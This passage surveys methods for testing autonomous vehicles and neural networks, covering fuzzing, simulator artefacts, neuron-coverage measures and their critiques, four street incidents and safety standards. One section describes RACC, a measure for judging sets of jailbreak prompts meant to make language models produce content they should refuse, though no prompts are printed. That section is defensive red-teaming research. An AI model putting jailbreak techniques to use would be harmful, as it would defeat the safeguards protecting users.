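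Some searches are designed to avoid repeat violations from the start. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a tool that learns from past results and discards starting scenarios unlikely to produce a new kind of violation. Known faults can also inflate violation counts. Liang and colleagues think Autoware had more violations than Apollo partly because it may fail to detect stationary or slow vehicles in CARLA, a problem other researchers had already reported.

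### Unstable simulators and invented worlds

The same scenario may end in a crash one time and a near miss the next. Shin lists several causes in simulators such as CARLA, including rounding errors and variation in the order in which the computer runs its tasks. This is a particular problem for failure-seeking search, which keeps the worst-scoring runs from each batch and so tends to select runs that scored badly partly by chance. Repeating the worst scenarios several times before using them to generate new ones would help, but the search could then test fewer new scenarios in the same time.

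A slow computer can also create false failures, because the driving software may react to sensor data that arrives late. DriveFuzz prevents this by making the software follow the simulator's clock. It also records every message between the programs so that engineers can replay a failure. Realistic behaviour is harder to guarantee. Liang and colleagues showed 12 of their videos to 30 experienced drivers, whose median rating was neutral or better for every video. But one driver doubted that a double lane-change collision would happen in the real world, and another complained that the cars were constantly changing lanes.

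Some newer simulators use a world model, a neural network that generates the surroundings as the car drives. It can generate events that nobody scripted, but some of these may be impossible, and it may not produce what the tester requested. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) requested 360 drives from one such system under conditions such as night rain and fog, and only 304 produced complete records. Measuring coverage by the conditions requested would have counted the other 56 too.

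Cui and colleagues also examined 1,219 dangerous-looking events from TeraSim, a program that generates traffic to provoke unsafe situations. They judged 690 of them to be artefacts caused by the simulation rather than the driving, as when a car makes an emergency stop at a broken link in the road map. They then compared ways of choosing 100 events for engineers to study.

| How the events were chosen | Coverage | Real failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
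|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24% | 15 | 55 |
| For coverage only | 24% | 17 | 58 |
| For danger only | 9% | 100 | 0 |
| For both, with a penalty for artefacts | 23% | 99 | 0 |

Choosing for coverage added almost nothing to what random choice had already achieved, and more than half of what it selected was useless. Choosing for danger selected only real failures, but from a narrow part of the space. It avoided artefacts because every collision in the data was real and every artefact was a case of hard braking. In a second set, which the team built to include more convincing artefacts, choosing for danger selected 25 of them.

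The combined method looks best, but it only works if someone has already identified the artefacts. Cui and colleagues checked a sample of 141 events and confirmed every artefact label. The labels as a whole matched in only 41% of cases, mainly because of disagreements over which failures were duplicates. Two careful teams could therefore report quite different numbers of distinct failures from the same runs.

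## Neuron coverage: measuring tests from inside a neural network

The coverage models for driving software sort tests by what happens on the road, and someone has to choose which dimensions to sort by. The fuzzer AFL avoids that choice by taking its categories from the program's own code. From 2017, researchers tried to do the same for neural networks, using neurons in place of lines of code.

### Why counting lines fails

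A neural network consists of many small computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the total. Training sets the weights. The code for this arithmetic is the same for every input, so a photo of a snowy road and a photo of a dry one run the same lines. A count of executed lines therefore can't show what the network has failed to learn about snow, because that depends on the weights.

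*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared code coverage with neuron coverage on fifteen networks. Ten randomly picked inputs were enough to run every line of code in all of them, but never activated more than 34% of a network's neurons. In the largest network, an image classifier with 94,059 neurons, they activated 0.3%.

Their alternative, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. Suppose an image network has only four neurons, each responding mainly to one feature. (Neurons in real networks seldom have such tidy meanings.)

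| Test image | Red | Wheels | Nose | Hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Red van | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Face | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the red car activates two of the four neurons, so coverage is 50%. The red van activates the same two, so coverage stays at 50%. The face activates the nose neuron, which brings coverage to 75%. If the tester lowers the threshold to 0.25, the hair neuron also counts as activated, and the same three images give 100% coverage.

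A network might mistake a clown's face for a car because of its red nose. Pei and colleagues use a red nose as an example of something ordinary tests are unlikely to include. In the table, different images already cover the red neuron and the nose neuron, so neuron coverage would not reveal that no test had activated both at once. Counting pairs of neurons would fix this, but 94,059 neurons form about 4.4 billion pairs.

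### DeepXplore: networks as each other's checker

Neuron coverage doesn't show whether a network's output is correct, so the DeepXplore tool also compares the outputs of several networks trained for the same task. If two of three networks classify an image as a car and the third classifies it as a face, at least one is wrong, and DeepXplore can detect this without anyone labelling the image.

The search starts from an image that all the networks classify alike, say as a car. The tool picks one network at random to turn against the others, and one neuron that no test has activated yet. It then tries to increase

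score = (other networks' confidence in "car") − λ₁ × (chosen network's confidence in "car") + λ₂ × (output of the inactive neuron)

The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂, which control how much each goal matters. The tool calculates how the score would change with each pixel, alters the image slightly in the direction that raises the score fastest, and repeats. Constraints keep the image plausible. One lets the tool only lighten or darken the whole image. Others let it cover a small rectangle or add black specks, like dirt on a lens.

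Suppose three networks are each 90% confident that the image is a car, the inactive neuron's output is 0.1, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.1. The score is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91. After some darkening, the other two networks are 85% and 88% confident, the chosen network is 30% confident, and the neuron's output is 0.4. The score rises to 0.85 + 0.88 − 0.30 + 0.04 = 1.47. If the chosen network's answer has changed to "face", the tool saves the image, records which neurons the image activated and moves to the next starting image. It stops when neuron coverage reaches a target.

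Pei and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, everyday photographs, road images with steering angles, PDF files and Android apps, with three networks for each. From 2,000 starting inputs, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network. In one, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but when the same picture was slightly darker, it turned right, towards a guardrail.

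Disagreement between networks is easy to check, but it misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues think shared mistakes are unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. But in their experiments, the three networks for each task learned from the same data. If the driving data contained no snowy roads, all three driving networks could fail on snow in the same way. The method also struggles when networks are nearly identical. It found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two digit-recognition networks whose training sets differed by a single image.

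Pei and colleagues ran the search on digits three times with the neuron term and three times without it to find out what coverage contributed. With the term, neuron coverage was just over one percentage point higher, and the tool found 12% fewer disagreements (2,114 instead of 2,394). They argue that these disagreements were more varied, because the altered images differed from the originals by 7% to 30% more on average. But the tool could only lighten or darken images in this experiment, so a larger difference mostly means a bigger change in brightness and does not show that the mistakes had more causes.

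### Finer measures

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single threshold with the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data. One of its five measures divides this range into equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. If the nose neuron ranged from 0 to 1 in training and the tester uses four sections, the outputs in the table (0.1, 0.2 and 0.9) reach two of them, or 50%. Boundary coverage counts outputs above or below the training range, such as 1.3, and strong activation coverage counts only those above it. The last two measures record which neurons are most active in each layer, either singly or as a pattern.

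Boundary coverage is the most promising of these criteria for finding unanticipated hazards. If a neuron's output falls outside its training range, the input has put the network in a state that training never produced, and testers don't need to know beforehand what kind of input would do that.

On a small digit-recognition network, the 10,000 standard test images reached 9.1% of the boundary regions. Ma and colleagues then added 10,000 adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to cause mistakes, and this raised the figure to 16.2%. They also divided each neuron's range into 10,000 sections, and the added images raised coverage of those sections from 39.7% to 52.3%. They concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of finding defects.

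However, they had also doubled the number of tests. If a neuron's outputs were spread evenly at random over 10,000 sections, the first 10,000 images would reach about 63% of them and another 10,000 would raise this to 86%, whether or not any image caused a mistake. Test-set size had distorted the results for ordinary programs in the same way. On the larger networks, the pattern measure was little more than a count of the tests, since 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different patterns.

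Other researchers nevertheless built tools on these measures. *RobOT* (2021) describes two of them: DeepHunter, a fuzzer that picks its starting inputs at random, and ADAPT, which combines several strategies for raising coverage.

### The case against neuron coverage

Three studies soon questioned whether raising coverage was worth the effort. In *Structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading* (2019), Zenan Li and colleagues reported that adversarial examples are spread throughout the finely divided space that these measures define, while natural inputs are sparse in it. A search designed to cause mistakes can therefore find them almost anywhere, and it raises coverage as it does so. The failures that coverage-guided tools report may result more from that search than from the coverage.

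In *There is limited correlation between coverage and robustness for deep neural networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared 25 measures on 100 networks. They found that raising coverage did not help improve robustness, which here means that a network keeps giving the right answer when someone alters the input slightly. This is weaker evidence about whether coverage helps find faults, since a test set can expose a weakness without making the network more robust.

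Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested neuron coverage more directly in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* They added a term to existing attack algorithms to increase neuron coverage, then examined the resulting test sets. Higher coverage led to fewer defects found, less natural inputs and a stronger bias towards particular answers. One likely reason is that making the image strange is the easiest way to trigger neurons that are hard to activate. Coverage-directed tests of aircraft software had a similar weakness, because their generator took the shortest route to each target. By 2022, papers proposing rival methods, such as *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, cited doubts about neuron coverage as a goal.

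Defenders of internal measures answered that the early ones were too crude. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) proposed NLC, which measures how neuron outputs are distributed in each layer. It calculates how much each neuron's output varies across the tests and how strongly each pair of neurons in a layer varies together, then adds up the sizes of these numbers. It needs no threshold. The clown's red nose would affect the score because it changes how the red and nose neurons vary together.

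But this score can fall when a tester adds a test. For example, if a neuron's outputs so far are 0 and 1, their variance is 0.25, and a third output of 0.5 lowers it to about 0.17. A variant called NLC+ skips tests that would lower the score, so the result depends on the order of the tests. Another newer measure, causality-aware coverage, is based on cause-and-effect links between neurons in different layers.

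### The missing comparison, on language models

Ren, Song and colleagues tested both the old and the new measures on language models in *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026). Lei Ma, who led the work on DeepGauge, is a co-author. The main results come from BERT, T5 and Llama-2, which have between 110 million and 7 billion parameters, small by current standards.

Ren and colleagues made the comparison that DeepGauge lacked. They began with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made two copies of each with small changes, such as a misspelt word. One copy left the model's answer unchanged, and the other made it wrong. The researchers then added either the harmless copies or the harmful ones to the original texts and measured the rise in coverage.

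The two increases were almost the same. For Llama-2 and similar models, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless copies and 22.1 with the harmful ones. Across all the measures and types of model, the average difference was about 0.3 points. The difference was statistically significant for several measures, but it is too small to be much use to a tester. Nearly all of the increase came from adding new text, whether or not it was harmful.

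The measures were better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two sets made by slightly altering a small number of them many times. On classification tasks, coverage ranked the three sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases. NLC and NLC+ did worst, with three correct rankings out of six. Coverage also gave higher scores to sets that drew on more categories of text in 30 of 33 cases. A tester who already has category labels can check the balance by counting them, so the measures are more useful for unlabelled text.

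The last experiment used coverage to guide a fuzzer. The fuzzer worked much like AFL, except that it kept a text for further changes if the text raised neuron coverage. Each method produced 10,000 altered texts.

| What guided the fuzzer | Texts that caused a mistake |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
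| All three | 2,045 |

The 15 extra mistakes from plain neuron coverage could easily be due to chance. The combination found 29% more than random changes, a larger gain than coverage gave in the York car tests. But measuring coverage takes time. The combined method took more than two hours on text-generation tasks, and Ren and colleagues give no time for the random method, which might have found just as many mistakes if it had run for as long. The table also counts failing texts, many of which may share a cause.

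### Counting safety-related directions

Most neurons in a language model have little to do with any particular hazard. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to judge sets of jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a model produce content it should refuse. They therefore measure only internal activity related to harmful requests.

They start with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts and record the model's hidden state for each, which is the long list of numbers that a middle layer passes on. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions along which these lists differ most. For a new prompt x, the activation of direction j is

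f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state of the calibration prompts, and v_j is the direction. The simplest of the six RACC measures is the share of directions whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test. Another counts pairs of directions that are active together. With 64 directions there are only 2,016 pairs, so the problem of the clown's nose becomes manageable. The others count dominant directions, levels of intensity, clusters of similar prompts and cases far from the centre of any cluster.

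Wei and colleagues added four kinds of prompt to a basic test set and recorded how much the scores rose. The table gives averages over three models with about 7 billion parameters each, on two collections of harmful requests, SorryBench and ORBench.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron measures, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron measures, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded copies | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
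| Harmless requests | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Further harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

RACC ranks the jailbreaks highest and barely responds to harmless requests, whereas the neuron measures respond most to harmless requests, presumably because the subjects of those requests are new to the test set. In another trial, half of the candidate prompts were reworded or harmless, so picking at random would give about 50% useful prompts. On SorryBench, 70% of the prompts selected using RACC were useful, compared with 25% of those selected using the neuron measures. Wei and colleagues did not compare RACC with simpler filters, such as a program that sorts prompts by subject, which would not need access to the model's internals.

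RACC's selectivity is a drawback when nobody anticipated the hazard. The overall score was 25% lower for test prompts from categories of harm missing from the calibration set than for prompts from the calibrated categories. Wei and colleagues rightly treat this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts, but it also means that prompts revealing a new kind of harm could look like poor tests. The calibration set can omit a hazard, just as a list of weather conditions can omit snow. Neuron measures don't depend on such a list, but they respond to so much else that a new hazard would be hard to pick out.

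### Neurons and maps of situations

An internal measure can show that a coverage cell is too coarse. Most maps of driving situations would put the two pictures of the bend in the same cell, perhaps "left-hand bend in daylight", yet the network steered in opposite directions. If tests from one cell activate very different neurons, the uniformity assumption is doubtful there, and the cell needs more tests or finer divisions. Some evidence suggests that neurons can be used this way. In a digit-recognition network that Pei and colleagues examined, two images of the same digit shared on average about 74 of roughly 84 active neurons, compared with 46 for two images of different digits.

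The external map is more useful when the network does not distinguish inputs that differ in an important way. If its training data contained no snow, a snowy verge might activate the same neurons as pale concrete. Adding a snowy scene to the tests would then not raise neuron coverage, but a map that lists snow as a surface would show an empty cell until such a scene was added.

Engineers can also act on that empty cell by testing in snow. An inactive neuron is harder to act on, because they may not know what would activate it or whether any realistic input could. When Pei and colleagues timed how long their tool took to reach 100% coverage, they left out the fully connected layers because some neurons there were so hard to activate. Retraining also changes what the neurons respond to, so a team has to measure neuron coverage again for each new version of the network but can keep the same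 map of situations.

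## Four street incidents and the tests that would have been needed

Accidents on real streets can show which conditions a test space left out. The four incidents below involve a test car, a delivery robot and two robotaxi fleets. The first question for each is whether a random generator could have produced the event, or whether the test space was missing a dimension. The second is whether a checker would have failed the run if the generator had produced the event.

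### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator at the wheel was streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. These details come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

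The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software predicted her path from her earlier positions and its classification of her. Uber's design had two weaknesses. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the street unless they were near a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the classification changed.

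| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
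| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software did not treat the situation as an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if that could no longer prevent a crash.

Any rule against hitting people would have flagged this run as a failure, so the checker was not the problem. A test generator could have produced the run only if it let pedestrians cross outside marked crossings, and one that let them cross anywhere would have produced it quickly.

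Even that might not have exposed the fault. According to the NTSB, the software could predict a mid-block crossing from a person's speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. If the simulator had always supplied the correct label, the car might have braked in time and passed the test. The test space therefore also needed to include unstable classifications, either from realistic simulated sensors or from faults seeded in the perception output, as Shin proposes.

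### Pittsburgh, 2019: harm done by standing still

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a powered wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue in Pittsburgh. A delivery robot was standing on the ramp she needed to reach the pavement, about three inches from the edge. It did not move, and the walk signal was ending, so she drove up the sloping side of the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her chair stuck. She describes the incident in *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021).

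The robot's owner, Starship Technologies, first apologised and blamed a mapping error at that junction, saying that its robots were meant to wait behind the ramp, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). After watching the robot's video, the company issued a new statement that left out the apology and said Ackerman had passed the robot without stopping. She replied, in The Pitt News' *Starship issues new statement after reviewing footage of viral incident* (2019), that how long she took to get past was irrelevant because the robot should not have been there. Both sides agree that she reached the pavement, so the robot obstructed her but did not trap her for long.

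In Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?*, Hollander uses the incident as an example of a specification bug and writes that the danger of a robot doing nothing "never occurred to anyone". Starship's first statement makes this doubtful. If the robots were supposed to wait behind the ramp, the requirement already existed and the fault was in the map. Engineers could have found it without random testing by comparing every planned waiting place with the positions of the ramps.

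A random generator would also have reached this situation easily. Delivery robots often wait at kerbs, so the generator only had to include someone who can't step over a kerb. If all the simulated pedestrians could walk, they would go round the robot.

The checker is harder to design. A collision rule would pass the run because the robot was stationary and touched nobody. A checker could instead compare how long people spend in the road when each scene is simulated with and without the robot, but somebody would still have to decide how much delay or detour counts as a failure. The run would pass under the rule implied by Starship's second statement, that a wheelchair user must not have to stop, but fail under the one implied by Ackerman's reply, that the ramp must be clear.

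### San Francisco, 2023: a second event after the collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet, according to the US Department of Justice. She survived with severe injuries.

Fortune (2024) reported that the software had classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over was supposed to make the car safer after a crash, but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) attributes the dragging to the car's failure to detect the woman underneath it. Cruise's design thus depended on the car correctly detecting what it had hit and where that person was. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the software lost track of her after the first impact and failed to detect her during the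 dragging, even though her legs were partly visible to one camera.

A random generator would rarely produce a run in which a person ends up under the test car. Suppose, using invented figures, that another driver hits a pedestrian in one run in 1,000, that one in 20 of those crashes throws the pedestrian in front of the test car, and that one in ten of those pedestrians ends up underneath it. The full sequence would then occur about once in 200,000 runs, and engineers would need about 600,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. They could avoid most of these runs by starting the simulation just after the impact, with a person already under the car, and varying what happens next.

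The simulation would also have to continue after the first collision, because a test that ends there, or even earlier as Franco-Vivo's did, cannot show the second event. Filtering out crashes that the car could not avoid is risky for the same reason. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* argues that the taxi had several ways to avoid the first impact, but even if it had had none, it could still have stayed where it was afterwards.

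An ordinary collision checker would have flagged the run for the impact rather than the dragging, so an engineer might have blamed the other driver and closed the case without noticing it. A separate rule could require the car to stay put after hitting a person until the car or a remote worker has confirmed where the person is. But a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, so the tests would need to include traffic coming from behind.

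### San Francisco, 2025: many cars stop together

In December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stalled during a power cut in San Francisco. One car stopped at a dark traffic light is a nuisance, but many stopped at once can block a district. If each car had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling in a given hour, the chance of ten particular cars all stalling in that hour would be 1 in 10³⁰. During a power cut, however, the stalls are not independent, because all the cars face the same problem at the same time.

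A fleet can fail even though each car does well in its own test. Suppose 200 cars are driving through an area with no working traffic lights. Each drives for two minutes between junctions, then requests confirmation from a remote worker that it may cross. Each reply takes a worker 30 seconds, and ten workers are on duty.

If only one car needs help, it waits 30 seconds at each junction and carries on, and a tester would probably pass it. But the ten workers can answer at most 20 requests a minute. With 200 cars asking, each car gets an answer only once every ten minutes on average. It drives for two of those minutes and stands still for the other eight, so about 160 cars are stationary at any moment. The workers could just about keep up with 50 cars, so a simulation of 40 would show little sign of the problem.

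To produce this failure, a test generator must be able to vary the number of cars and introduce a fault that affects them all, which a single-car test can't do. Random generation would then find the failure quickly, because a power cut with a large fleet is enough to cause it. The checker also has to cover the whole fleet, for example by counting blocked junctions or measuring the share of cars standing still, because all 200 cars would pass a rule that each car must stop safely when uncertain.

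### What the evidence pointed to beforehand

A missing dimension is easy to name after an accident, so it is fairer to judge a coverage model by what its designers could have learned from the evidence available at the time.

Uber had plenty of evidence that people crossed mid-block, but its software's design made no allowance for them. It trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met them during tests. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The city had put up four signs on the central reservation telling people not to cross, next to decorative brickwork that looked like a path.

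That stretch of road, however, had no recorded pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, and in none had the test car hit a pedestrian. A team that chose its test dimensions from crash records alone would probably have worked on rear-end crashes.

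Martines (2019) reports in *Access Concerns Take Robots Off Oakland, Pa., Sidewalks* that Pittsburgh had required Starship to meet disability and community groups before it could get a permit, because officials were "explicitly concerned about the experience of wheelchair users". Another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, described being stuck behind a robot on a ramp for three changes of the traffic lights. According to The Spoon, she had reported being blocked by one earlier that month. The evidence was specific and would have been easy to act on.

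The case against Cruise is weaker. The NTSB's report on Tempe, published four years earlier, records that the impact pushed the woman under the Volvo, which carried her along, and that she came to rest 75 feet away. So it was already public knowledge that a person could end up beneath an automated car. But in Tempe this all happened in one crash, and it would have taken some imagination to foresee a car that stops and then drives off again.

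Power cuts and dark traffic lights were well-known problems before December 2025. Two months earlier, a presentation by Hollander had also suggested generalising the Pittsburgh incident to a "stationary-AV Tsunami bug", presumably meaning driverless cars that stand still and block people trying to escape. The example was hypothetical, but a stalled fleet could do something similar in any emergency.

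Hollander also describes verification as reducing risk as much as possible each week with fixed resources. A team could find some evidence for hundreds of dimensions and cannot test them all thoroughly, so missing one is not always negligent. But leaving out mid-block pedestrians or blocked ramps is hard to defend, because people had already encountered both on the streets where the machines were running. A team can check its foresight by saving a dated copy of its coverage model and counting how many later incidents fall into cells the model already had.

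### From one incident to a family of tests

After the Tempe crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that the new version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This helps check that the repair works, but it covers only one person on one path, and the engineers knew what had gone wrong when they made the changes. The recording also shows the road only from where the original car was, so it becomes less accurate once the new software brakes and the car falls behind its old position.

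Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have performed in 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and crossing angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Someone who ran only one variation, picked at random, would have had an 85% chance of seeing no collision and might have concluded that the braking always worked. But Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a person walking in a straight line at constant speed, so none of the 20 simulations tested the unstable classification that had caused errors in Uber's software.

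A wider family would vary the circumstances that contributed to the failure as well as the woman's movements. For example:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Where the person crosses | Marked crossing, near a junction, mid-block |
| What they have with them | Nothing, bicycle, pram, suitcase, shopping trolley |
| Light | Day, dusk, night |
| Speed | Slow walk, brisk walk, run |
| Classification | Steady, changes once, changes repeatedly |

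This gives 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 405 combinations, and the Tempe crash falls in one of them. A team that can't run all 405 could cover every pair of values, which takes at least 15 tests, and choose its remaining tests at random. A fix that only made the software recognise people with bicycles would pass a replay of the crash but might fail for a person with a shopping trolley.

The next step is to look for the same weakness in other situations. Hollander suggests working from general hazard patterns, such as mistaken identity and changes of mode. Both apply to the Cruise incident, in which the car lost track of a person and then switched from driving to pulling over. Test variants could include a fallen motorcyclist, a child hidden by a parked van, or a car that restarts after a fault while someone is standing close to it.

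Objects other than robots can cause the problem seen in the Pittsburgh incident. A wheelchair user in Seattle told Bennett and colleagues that, late one night, a man had left a rental bicycle on the ramp she was heading for. To reach another ramp, she had to go through part of the road where cars had a green light. A test generator could therefore usefully vary what a stationary object blocks, who needs to get past, and how quickly. Such a generator could also produce a taxi stopped across a fire station's exit.

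Hollander recommends mixing many such dimensions lightly instead of exploring one in depth. His example is a collision between a Cruise car and a fire engine that was running a red light on the wrong side of the road. New dimensions from an incident should therefore be added to the main generator, where they can be combined with snow, darkness and heavy traffic, as well as to a list of old accidents to replay.

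Designing tests from an incident requires an accurate account of it. According to the Department of Justice, Cruise's report to the federal road safety regulator left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Another company that designed its tests from that report would have covered the first collision but not the dragging.

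## Safety standards for automated driving and the estimate of remaining risk

Before a driverless car carries the public, someone must decide whether it has been tested enough. Standards and laws increasingly tie that decision to the scenarios the tests have covered. Statistical methods can also be used to judge what the tests have missed, but the simplest formulas rest on assumptions that often don't hold for tests of driverless cars.

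### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that a vehicle causes when none of its parts has broken. The Tempe crash fits this description because Uber's sensors detected the pedestrian, but its software did not account for her crossing mid-block. The standard sorts scenarios into four kinds, by whether the engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. The courier robot could encounter scenarios of all four kinds.

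| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Braking on a wet road, which the robot has passed in tests | Braking on ice, where tests have shown that it skids |
| Unknown | A street full of soap bubbles, which nobody has tested but the robot would handle well | Swerving onto a snow-covered verge |

Engineers first look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness. Hodge and colleagues explain that engineers then reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would far outweigh the added safety. They check that the vehicle can handle the known scenarios and search for unknown ones with methods such as randomised simulation.

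If a random run produces the skid on the snowy verge, that scenario becomes known but remains unsafe. It becomes safe once the engineers change the software and the robot passes new tests. They could also keep the robot indoors when there is snow on the ground, which takes the scenario out of its operational design domain.

Scenarios that were known to be safe can also become unsafe. A software update may break something that used to work, and electric scooters may appear on streets where the engineers had never tested for them. The number of unknown unsafe scenarios does not measure the risk, since one that happens every day matters more than a thousand that each happen once a century. Nobody can list all the unknown scenarios, so the company has to gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

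### Coverage in the rules

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, is a voluntary standard for products that work without a human driver. A company that follows it writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its product is safe enough for a stated use. According to the University of York's *Situation hyperspace* (2020), the evidence should combine formal analysis, tests of the program's behaviour and its internal structure, closed-course driving and public-road driving. The standard can't prescribe everything, so each company has to work out how much scenario coverage its case needs.

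The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union. The Commission amended it in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), and it remains in force. In the recitals of the 2022 text, the European Union undertakes to set parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios and criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's safety concept addresses them. A French transport ministry document, DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), describes the aim as covering the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations, with a small set of essential scenarios and lessons from vehicles already in use.

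A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. The United Nations (2026) sent the first, UN Regulation No. 185, to its treaty's members on 30 July. It will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, covers the United States among others. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, explains that each country decides how much of it to put into national law. China already has its own mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to the rule-tracking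 website GlobalAutoRegs.

Regulation 185 is unusually explicit about coverage, and Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes its main provisions. The manufacturer must explain how it finds, generates and selects scenarios, and must show "reasonable coverage of the ODD [operational design domain] and its boundaries". It must also state the method, metrics and targets it used to decide what was reasonable. Assessors look at the combined coverage from simulation, test tracks and real roads. They can measure coverage by the scenarios tested and by the driving skills the vehicle showed.

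The quoted provisions don't set a coverage percentage. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. That flexibility makes sense because robotaxis and motorway lorries face such different conditions, but it also means that a target of 100% coverage can be easy or impossible to meet, depending on what is counted. For example, a few dozen tests may cover every pair of values, while covering every full combination could take millions. Mühlenstädt and Bause note that teams usually count one factor at a time, or at most two or three together.

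An assessor can ask which combinations the estimate of remaining risk leaves out. A provision proposed during the drafting of the rules, published by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors call for variations on the manufacturer's tests, including some outside the operational design domain. This is useful because assessors may not share the assumptions of the people who built the car. Still, the duty to select scenarios covers "reasonably foreseeable" situations. A delivery robot blocking a wheelchair ramp would qualify, since people in Pittsburgh had already complained about it. For hazards that nobody could reasonably foresee, the rules depend more on what happens after release. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists continuous monitoring, reporting and on-board data recording among the manufacturer's duties.

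### How many miles without a death

The most direct evidence of safety would be a long record of driving in which nobody died. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how long that record would have to be. If F is the chance of a failure in each mile and C is the confidence wanted, the number of failure-free miles is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

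This is the detection formula rearranged. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, the numerator is about −3.0 and the denominator about −0.0000000109, which gives 275 million miles. The table shows how much further a fleet would have to drive to support stronger claims at the same confidence.

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
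|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no failures at all, that the rate is no worse than the human rate | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
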